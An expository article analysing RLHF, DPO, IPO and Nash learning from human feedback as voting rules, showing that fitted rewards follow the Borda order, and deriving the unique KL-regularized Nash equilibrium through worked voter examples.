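# KL-regularized preference optimization as a collective choice rule

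## How can training on human preferences be a voting rule?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. That alone does not make it follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the answers people pick. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, called RLHF the primary strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making their models more capable and controllable.

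People often disagree about which answer is better. One model has to serve all of them, so the training procedure has to settle their disagreements, whether or not anyone has considered how. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, studies procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers can therefore ask the same questions about a training method as about an electoral system, such as whether a majority gets its way and whether adding a candidate can change the winner. Unlike an election, training also penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, which already makes some answers far more likely than others.

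### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose someone asks a model whether to lend money to a brother. The model's *policy* for this prompt, written π, gives the probability of each possible response. Training starts from a fixed policy, the *reference model* π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before preference training.

Annotators then see pairs of responses drawn from the *comparison distribution* D and choose the response they prefer in each pair. Often the model generates these responses, in which case D and π_ref coincide, but people may also write some by hand. With enough annotators, the choices reveal the *preference probability* P(a ≻ b), the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers response a to response b. P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add to one, and P(a ≻ a) is one half.

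The next step condenses the comparisons into scores. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the assumption that each response a has a number r(a), its *reward*, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal rewards each get half the choices. A response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73% of them, and one whose reward is higher by 6 gets 99.8%. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, they train a second neural network, the reward model, to assign these rewards.

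Finally, the developers tune the policy to maximize

E_{a∼π}[r(a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy gives. The second is the penalty. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference gives each of three responses a probability of one third and the new policy always gives the same one, the divergence is log 3, about 1.1. Had the reference given that response only 1%, it would be log 100, about 4.6. For a response with probability zero under the reference it is infinite, so no finite reward can bring such a response into use. The *KL coefficient* τ sets the price of departing: a large τ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small τ lets the human judgments decide.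 (Notation varies a good deal between papers. Many write β for τ, and some write β for 1/τ.)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without training a separate reward model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use P directly instead of scores and look for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any rival policy.

### When people disagree

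The Bradley-Terry step is ordinary statistical estimation if everybody shares one underlying taste and sometimes misjudges. In that case, the 40% who chose b over a were mistaken, and more data will give better estimates of the true rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this view assumes annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. If the 40% really do prefer b, there is no true score to recover. The fit still returns one number per response, but that number is a compromise between people, and the choice of loss function determines which compromise.

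For example, suppose five voters rank three responses. Response a is a firm "no, don't lend it", b is "lend only what you can afford to lose", and c is a clumsier wording of b. Three voters rank a first, then b, then c. The other two rank b first, then c, then a. If P(x ≻ y) is the fraction of voters who prefer x to y, then P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, P(a ≻ c) = 0.6 and P(b ≻ c) = 1.

No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits these five people's choices. For response a to win 60% of choices against b, its reward must exceed b's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. It must exceed c's by the same amount. But then b and c have equal rewards, and the model predicts an even split between them, when every voter prefers b. Each voter is consistent, so the misfit comes from combining their preferences. Any reward function must misstate some of the comparisons, and we cannot decide from statistics alone which ones it should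 misstate.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care, even before any fitting starts, because P(a ≻ b) measures only how many people prefer a. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each annotator contributes a single comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can't be distinguished from one split into two equal and hostile camps, since P(a ≻ b) is one half in both cases.

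An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. They observe that preference-learning objectives implement particular voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral about aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues write that, with annotators from diverse backgrounds, reward modelling is a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

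### Votes in, probabilities out

A *randomized voting rule* takes people's preferences and returns probabilities over the options, instead of naming a winner as everyday voting rules do. Social choice theorists call these probabilities a lottery. For a given prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses. In terms of inputs and outputs, preference training is therefore a randomized voting rule that takes P, plus the extra inputs D, π_ref and τ, and returns a policy.

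Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concede that deciding a US presidential election by lottery would be highly controversial. They find lotteries more natural where a group decides often and the stakes are low, as when coworkers choose where to have lunch. A language model is closer to the second case in at least one respect, since it may answer the same question thousands of times and normally picks its words at random. Conitzer and colleagues add that any single answer to a controversial question omits some relevant considerations, so always giving the same one may be unfair to one side of the debate.

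Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare RLHF with elections in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, and the match is loose in places. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees a tiny part of them, and few annotators see any given response. The annotators also may not resemble the people who will use the model. The output differs too, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged.

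Theorists mostly get around this with an idealization called the *tabular setting*, which assumes one prompt, a finite list of responses, a separate free reward or probability for each response, and exact knowledge of P. Though simplified, this setting shows what training would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, so more data won't fix a defect found there. Good properties found there carry over to other settings less reliably. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of a response's features. Such a model can rank b above a even when every annotator prefers a, a mistake that never occurs in the tabular setting.

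### Borda, Condorcet and the maximal lottery

Two eighteenth-century French scholars disagreed about who should win an election, and both of their answers appear in preference training.

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed points. With three options, a voter's favorite gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Among the five voters above, b collects 7 points, a 6 and c 2. The version that suits language models is the *Borda score*, the probability that a response is preferred to one drawn from the comparison distribution:

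Borda(a) = Σ_b D(b) · P(a ≻ b)

When D is uniform, this puts the responses in the same order as the points do. The table gives each response's share of votes against the others and the resulting score.

| Response | against a | against b | against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Borda's method elects b, which gains many points because every voter ranks it above c. Reward-based training also favors b, since in the tabular setting the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by Borda score.

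The Marquis de Condorcet looked at majorities. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. Here that is a, since 60% of voters prefer it to b and 60% prefer it to c. So Borda and Condorcet can disagree with just five voters and three responses. A defender of Borda can point out that two of the five voters rank a last. A defender of Condorcet can reply that three of the five prefer a to b, and that c, a clumsy response that nobody prefers to b, should not affect the choice between them.

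Condorcet's criterion does not always identify a winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called x, y and z.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x | y | z |
| 4 | x | z | y |
| 9 | y | z | x |
| 4 | z | x | y |
| 2 | z | y | x |

Majorities prefer x to y (12 to 11), y to z (13 to 10), and z to x (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Three voting rules give three different winners on these ballots. Borda count elects z, with 25 points to 24 for y and 20 for x. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects x. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle and so elects y.

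The *maximal lottery* deals with cycles by randomizing. Let two lotteries compete: draw one response from each and ask a randomly chosen person which is better. A lottery p is maximal if it gets at least half the votes, on average, against every other lottery q:

Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · q(b) · P(a ≻ b) ≥ 1/2

At least one maximal lottery always exists. The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games, so some authors call the lottery the von Neumann winner. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that winner, so in the small electorate it always returns a.

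For the 23 voters it has to mix. In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 1 vote for x over y, 3 for y over z and 7 for z over x. So x gets 3/11, y gets 7/11, and z, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share, 1/11. Against x, this lottery loses by 1 vote in the 7/11 of cases where it draws y and wins by 7 votes in the 1/11 where it draws z, so its expected margin is zero. The same holds against y and z.

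How often cycles arise among real judgments of model responses is an empirical question. Brandl and colleagues report that most political elections seem to have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters, under a standard model of political opinion, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty. A prompt has far more than fifty possible responses, though many will be responses that nobody seriously prefers.

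Nash learning from human feedback follows Condorcet's approach to voting. Without the KL penalty, the policy it seeks is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes this identification. With the penalty, it seeks a *regularized equilibrium*, the one policy that is a best reply to itself when both players are penalized for departing from the reference policy.

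### What one can ask of a voting rule

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by proving which properties, called axioms, each rule satisfies. Nine axioms come up repeatedly in work on preference training. In the table, *clones* are options that are adjacent in every voter's ranking, such as two wordings of the same answer.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | It matters how many people hold a preference, and not who they are. |
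| Neutrality | Renaming the options renames the result and changes nothing else. |
| Unanimity (Pareto) | If everyone prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b. A stricter form for lotteries gives b probability zero. |
| Condorcet consistency | If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule selects it. |
| Population consistency | If two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. |
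| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the rule ranks a against b depends only on how people rank a against b. |
| Clone invariance | Adding clones of one option leaves the probabilities of all the other options unchanged. |
| Composition consistency | Clone invariance holds, and clones divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. |
| Strategyproofness | Nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. |

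The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule that always produces a coherent group ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences determine the group's ranking. Rules usually avoid dictatorship by giving up some independence. Borda's method does this. In the example, b leads a only because of the votes it wins against the clumsy response c.

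Borda's method satisfies population consistency, which is more or less its defining virtue. Rules that choose winners without randomizing cannot satisfy both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Brandl and colleagues showed that this conflict disappears once a rule may return lotteries. Under mild technical conditions, the maximal lottery is the only randomized rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency, and it is also Condorcet-consistent. This theorem is the main reason the maximal lottery is well regarded in this literature, but it applies to the pure rule, without a reference model.

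### How the two fields met

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) was one of the first attempts to apply voting theory to RLHF. It drew on Arrow's theorem and a related impossibility result by Amartya Sen on individual rights. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley that brought together people from computer science, philosophy and mathematics. They argued that developers should choose an aggregation rule openly, for instance by having a jury rank the responses to each prompt and merging the rankings with a stated voting method before training a reward model on the result.

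Dai and Fleisig, writing at the same time, doubted that every classical axiom carries over. They gave equal weight to *distortion*, the average benefit a rule can lose in the worst case because votes don't record how strongly people feel. Ge and colleagues, who worked on their paper from September 2023 to May 2024, remarked on the "slew" of independent papers that appeared in those months. They singled out the work of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who had found that RLHF implicitly applies Borda's method. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity in the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

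Most of this early work left out the KL penalty, which essentially all practical RLHF uses. Conitzer and colleagues mention regularization as one of several design decisions in the last stage of training. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says that the connection between the two fields had "thus far ignored" the penalty. That is a little too sweeping, because Munos and colleagues built the penalty into their game and proved that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also kept a limit on KL divergence throughout, and described ordinary voting as the special case in which the limit does not bind. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, started from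 the penalty and asked which rule emerges when many models, each with its own preference data, also adjust to one another.

The complaint is largely right about the axioms, though. The classical theorems cover the case where the penalty doesn't affect the outcome, so they don't cover training with τ above zero.

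## Which rule does reward-based training apply?

In reward-based training, developers first fit the rewards using only P and D, then tune the policy with a KL penalty. In the tabular setting, the first step is Borda's method and the second reweights the reference model.

### Fitted rewards follow the Borda order

Write σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) for the logistic function, and suppose that both responses in a pair come independently from D. With unlimited data, the fit minimizes

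L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero. Response y appears in the sum both as the winner and as the loser of comparisons, and collecting the two kinds of term gives

D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0

For any response that D can produce, this means

Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

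The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y against a random opponent, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The two must be equal for every response, though the fitted rewards may mispredict individual match-ups.

Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response and strictly increasing in t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

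In the five-voter electorate with uniform D, solving these equations gives rewards of 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. Only the differences between the rewards matter.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Each response's predicted shares add up to the correct total, which is 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c. Matching these totals requires giving b a higher reward than a, even though a majority prefers a to b.

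The equality of predicted and actual win rates appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Halpern and colleagues note that all of them assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true of the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) gave the statement about rankings in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then proved it for RLHF with annotators who disagree, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version adds a small penalty on large rewards because some sets of votes have no finite best fit. The proof still holds when pairs are drawn uniformly, since the term this adds also rises with r(y).

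### What a Borda score counts

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret Borda(y) as the average, over people, of the share of responses in D that each person ranks below y, counting ties as half. In the example, three voters rank b in the middle (a share of 0.5) and two rank it first (0.83), so the average is 0.63.

This average doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Reward-based training follows the majority's preference, even though mentioning the grant would do more good on average. They add that discounting strong feelings can also help, because catering to whoever has the most extreme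 preferences could be dangerous.

Polarizing responses do badly on the Borda score. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. For options below 0.8, everyone's utility equaled that number. For options above 0.8, half the population got twice the number and the other half got nothing. Average utility therefore kept rising with the number, but the Borda score fell from about 0.9 to about 0.45 just past 0.8. The fitted rewards followed the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner under such a rule as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and report the long-standing complaint that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones.

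The theorem applies whatever the source of the disagreement, so it also covers annotators who apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half harmlessness. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness alone in 52%, and the one trained on both in 25%. This is consistent with Borda aggregation, but most ways of pooling the two criteria would also have given a figure between 4% and 52%.

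### From rewards to a policy

The second step maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

τ · Σ_y π(y) · log( π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/τ} / π(y) )

Now let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/τ}, and define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/τ} / Z

The objective then equals τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives this standard proof.

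That factor, e^{r(y)/τ} / Z, is the *boost*, a response's probability after training divided by its probability under the reference. Z is the same for all responses, so the boosts are in the same order as the rewards, which is the Borda order, but the final probabilities may be in a different order. Suppose the reference gives 90% to a and 5% to each of the other two responses, and annotators still saw uniformly drawn pairs. The table shows the final probabilities, with boosts in brackets.

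| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 (1.02) | 0.07 (1.38) | 0.01 (0.29) |
| 0.2 | 0.80 (0.89) | 0.20 (4.07) | 0.0001 (0.002) |
| 0.1 | 0.46 (0.51) | 0.54 (10.8) | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.96 (19.2) | almost 0 |

Response b has the largest boost in every row, and would have it for any reference and any τ. But a stays the most likely answer until τ falls to about 0.106. Someone who only sampled from the trained model at τ = 0.2 would conclude that Condorcet's candidate had won, even though the votes had counted against it.

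As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the Borda winner among the responses that the reference can produce. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit the maximal Borda rule.

### DPO computes the same policy

DPO skips the reward model, which might suggest that it also escapes Borda's method. It doesn't. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(y) = τ · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

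The Bradley-Terry loss contains only differences between rewards, so the unknown constant τ · log Z cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

−Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ( τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ · log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) )

This is the DPO loss. Each policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, up to an added constant. The DPO loss of the policy equals the reward-fitting loss of those rewards, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, showed this for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the two optima coincide for any preferences, as long as finite rewards minimize the reward-fitting loss. DPO therefore also boosts responses in Borda order.

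### Using the Borda score itself as the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place these methods in a family they call ΨPO. A member of the family picks an increasing function Ψ and maximizes

E_{y∼π, z∼D}[Ψ(P(y ≻ z))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The same proof as before shows that the optimum is the reference times e^{g(y)/τ}, up to normalization, where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) over z. If Ψ is the log-odds, logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is ordinary RLHF. If the model doesn't hold, the result no longer matches RLHF. In the five-voter electorate, every voter prefers b to c, so b's average log-odds is infinite, but its fitted reward is 0.31.

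The simplest choice is to leave P as it is. Then g(y) is the Borda score, and

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^{Borda(y)/τ}

This *identity version* maximizes the votes that the policy wins against responses from D, minus the penalty. (Nash training replaces the fixed opponent D with the policy itself.) The practical algorithm, identity preference optimization or IPO, needs no reward model either. For each recorded comparison, IPO computes the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's boost to the rejected one's, and uses squared error to push this number towards 1/(2τ). When people disagree about a pair, their comparisons set opposite targets, and squared error favors the average of those targets.

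Both versions boost responses in the same order but by different amounts. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, reward-based training on the five voters' preferences puts 95% of the probability on b and 5% on a. The identity version puts 65% on b, 33% on a and 2% on c.

### Two responses, and the trouble with unanimity

The contrast is easiest to follow with only two responses, where a share q of people prefers a to b. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, with r(a) − r(b) = logit(q). The difference between the Borda scores is q − 1/2, whatever D is. Taking the ratio of the two final probabilities gives

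- reward-based training: log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + logit(q)/τ
- identity version: log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (q − 1/2)/τ

The reference supplies the starting log-odds, the vote adds to them, and τ sets how much weight the vote gets relative to the reference. When the reference favors neither option, a's final probability is as follows.

| Share q for a | Reward-based, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 1 | Reward-based, τ = 0.1 | Identity, τ = 0.1 |
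|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.99 |

At τ = 1, reward-based training reproduces the vote shares exactly. At τ = 0.1, a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers. Without any penalty, even a 51% majority gets all of them, and Kim and colleagues object that a tiny shift in opinion can then flip the whole policy from one response to the other. The penalty removes this jump because both formulas change smoothly with q, but the change can still be steep. For example, at τ = 0.01, reward-based training turns 51% of the votes into 98% of the answers.

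The identity version's gentler results in the table partly reflect the scale of τ. Near an even split, logit(q) is close to 4(q − 1/2), so dividing the identity version's τ by four makes the two versions nearly agree. With τ = 0.025, for example, the identity version also gives 98% when q = 0.6. No rescaling removes the difference near unanimity, because q − 1/2 approaches one half as q approaches 1, while logit(q) grows without limit.

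Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that if everyone prefers a to b, the fitted reward difference is infinite, and b's final probability is zero for every τ, however large. The penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, the penalty for always answering a is τ · log 2, which is finite, so the infinite reward difference outweighs it. Under the identity version, a unanimous vote adds only 1/(2τ) to the log-odds, so a large τ still keeps the policy near the reference.

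The labels for a pair are often unanimous, even though the whole population may rarely be. If 80% of people prefer response a and three of them label the pair, all three pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most pairs in real datasets have fewer than three labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies over three responses on a dataset with one comparison per pair, in which the first response beat the other two and the second beat the third. The DPO policy ended up always giving the first response at every τ they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

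Another of their examples is less convincing. Of its four responses, the first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the others, and the fourth beats every rival with probability 0.75. They report that at τ = 0.1 DPO picks the first and IPO the fourth, and they attribute the difference to the 0.99 probability. But with uniformly drawn pairs, the fourth response has a Borda score of 0.69 and the first only 0.50. By the theorem above, DPO's exact optimum also boosts the fourth response most. The reported difference probably comes from the sampled data or the training run rather than the rule.

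With more than two responses, a unanimous preference between two of them doesn't necessarily make the penalty ineffective. In the example, all five voters prefer b to c, but the rewards are finite because c sometimes beats a and a sometimes beats b. The rewards diverge when the responses can be split into two groups so that no member of one ever beats a member of the other. The simplest case is when one response never loses.

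This problem is less severe for ordinary RLHF in practice, because developers regularize the reward model and stop its training early, so it never reaches infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting as crucial for keeping the policy near the reference, and DPO loses it by dropping the reward model. How strongly RLHF keeps the policy near the reference therefore depends on both τ and whatever kept the rewards finite, but only τ appears in the formula.

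### The comparison distribution chooses the opponents

Changing D can change the Borda winner without anyone changing their mind. In the five-voter electorate, the definitions give

Borda(b) − Borda(a) = 0.5 · D(c) − 0.1

Response b leads only when the clumsy response c makes up more than a fifth of the comparison distribution. Under uniform sampling, c makes up a third, so b leads. With the same five voters but c at only a tenth, response a would have the higher score, the higher reward and the larger boost.

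When D and π_ref coincide, π_ref is both the starting point that the votes reweight and the source of opponents. The reference in the earlier table gives c probability 5%. If annotators had seen pairs drawn from that reference rather than uniform pairs, the largest boost would have gone to a instead of b.

The comparison data D must also cover every response the policy can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a case where the reference policy can produce three responses, but only two appear in comparisons. The loss determines the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but leaves the third's probability open, so infinitely many policies fit equally well. The starting point and the network determine which one training reaches.

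The proof needs one more thing, that all responses face the same mix of opponents. Suppose annotators compare a only with b, and c only with b, equally often. Then b wins 70% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, but the fit puts a's reward 0.41 above b's, because it corrects for b's easy opponent. Calling RLHF "Borda count" is therefore exact for independently drawn pairs and only approximate for a dataset with lopsided pairings. (*Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that such pairings can also make the loss of average utility much worse.)

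### Majority labels give a different rule

When several annotators judge the same pair, developers may keep only the majority's choice, so a 60% majority counts as 100%. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent deployments do this on purpose and treat the minority's votes as noise. The first-order condition still holds, with the simplified votes in place of P. Under uniform sampling, a response's score then depends only on how many majority contests it wins. Ranking options by that number is the *Copeland rule*, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

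Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting rewards to majority labels implements this rule, which they recommend because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Among the five voters, *a* now wins two contests, *b* wins one and *c* wins none. But *a* never loses in the majority labels, so its reward has no finite value, and the exact optimum gives *a* probability 1 at every τ. The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Majority labels therefore satisfy Condorcet's criterion by removing the effect of the KL penalty, unless a limit on the rewards restores it.

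A cycle has the opposite effect. In the 23-voter example each option wins one contest and loses one, so all three rewards are equal. Training then returns the reference model unchanged at every τ, even though z beat x by 15 votes to 8.

Xiao and colleagues also offer the Copeland result as an explanation of why RLHF works well. They argue that cost usually limits developers to one labeler per pair, so every recorded preference is already 0 or 1, and ordinary fitting finds the Condorcet winner if the data contain one. However, the winner in the recorded labels may not be the population's winner. If a different random voter labels each pair in the five-voter electorate, a, the Condorcet winner, beats both rivals in the labels 36% of the time, while b, the Borda winner, does so 40% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. On average, each response's number of recorded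 wins equals the sum of its preference probabilities against its rivals, so ranking responses by their average wins gives the Borda order. A real reward model shares its parameters across many similar prompts, so it probably averages over single labels in much the same way.

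## What does regularized Nash training compute?

Reward-based training scores each response against fixed opponents, the responses in D. Nash learning from human feedback, as Munos and colleagues defined it, scores each response against the output of the policy being trained. These opponents change whenever the policy does, so training settles only at a policy that is the best reply to itself.

### Two policies and a price for departing

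The method starts from the contest behind the maximal lottery. Two players choose policies π and π′ for the same prompt, and their responses compete for a random person's vote. To write down the expected votes, extend P from responses to policies by averaging:

P(y ≻ π) = Σ_z π(z) · P(y ≻ z)

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y π(y) · P(y ≻ π′)

Each player also pays τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference. The first player chooses π to maximize

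V(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

and the second chooses π′ to minimize it. The second player's payoff is 1 − V, which is the same expression with the roles swapped, so neither side has an advantage. The coefficient τ converts divergence into votes. At τ = 0.1, moving a policy from the reference to a divergence of 1 costs as much as losing ten percentage points of the vote.

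Munos and colleagues add the penalty partly because a learned model of P is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference. Another reason, from Ye, Xiong and colleagues' *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), is that the penalty keeps the policy random when the reference is random.

### There is exactly one equilibrium

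A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own. To find one, hold the opponent π′ fixed. The last term of V is then a constant, and the first player maximizes

E_{y∼π}[P(y ≻ π′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the tuning objective of reward-based training, with P(y ≻ π′) as the reward. The derivation in the previous section therefore gives the unique best reply, which is π_ref(y) · e^{P(y ≻ π′)/τ} divided by its sum over all responses. If a policy is the best reply to itself, both players can use it and neither can gain by switching. Such a policy solves

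π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^{P(y ≻ π)/τ}

A solution always exists. The best reply changes continuously with the opponent, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from the set of policies into itself leaves some policy unchanged. (Munos and colleagues use a minimax theorem instead.)

To see that there is only one solution, suppose that p and q both solve the equation. Take logarithms and subtract:

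log(p(y)/q(y)) = [P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q)]/τ + constant

Multiply both sides by p(y) − q(y) and sum over the responses that the reference can produce. The constant drops out because p and q both sum to one. The left side becomes KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), and the right side becomes

[P(p ≻ p) − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + P(q ≻ q)]/τ

The first and last terms are one half each, and the middle two add up to −1, so the total is zero. Two KL divergences can only sum to zero if both are zero, which means p = q.

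The two players might still use different policies in equilibrium, p against q. By symmetry, q against p would then also be an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. So p against p and q against q would be equilibria too, and the argument above again gives p = q.

The proof uses only τ > 0 and the fact that P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add to one, so it holds even when there are majority cycles. We write π_τ for the unique solution, the regularized equilibrium.

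At equilibrium each player's payoff is one half. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove this for a whole class of penalties that includes KL. Since no rival π′ can push the first player below one half,

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

A rival can therefore win a majority against π_τ only if it is further from the reference than π_τ is. This makes π_τ a maximal lottery among the policies that are no further from the reference than it is. When the rival is the reference itself, people prefer π_τ with probability at least 1/2 + τ · KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref).

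### The same formula with different opponents

Reward-based training, its identity version and Nash training all multiply the reference by an exponential. They differ in the exponent.

| Method | Exponent for response y | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | r(y)/τ | D, through the fitted rewards |
| Identity version | P(y ≻ D)/τ, the Borda score over τ | D |
| Nash training | P(y ≻ π)/τ | the policy's own responses |

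Nash training also boosts responses in Borda order, then, but it computes the Borda scores against the policy that results.

D no longer appears in the formula. It still determines which comparisons people make, but with unlimited data, a model that takes two responses as input will recover P(y ≻ z) from any D that covers the relevant pairs. Fitted rewards, however, depend on D unless the Bradley-Terry model fits P exactly. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep a preference model from one round of training to the next and add data to it, but must relearn a reward model completely.

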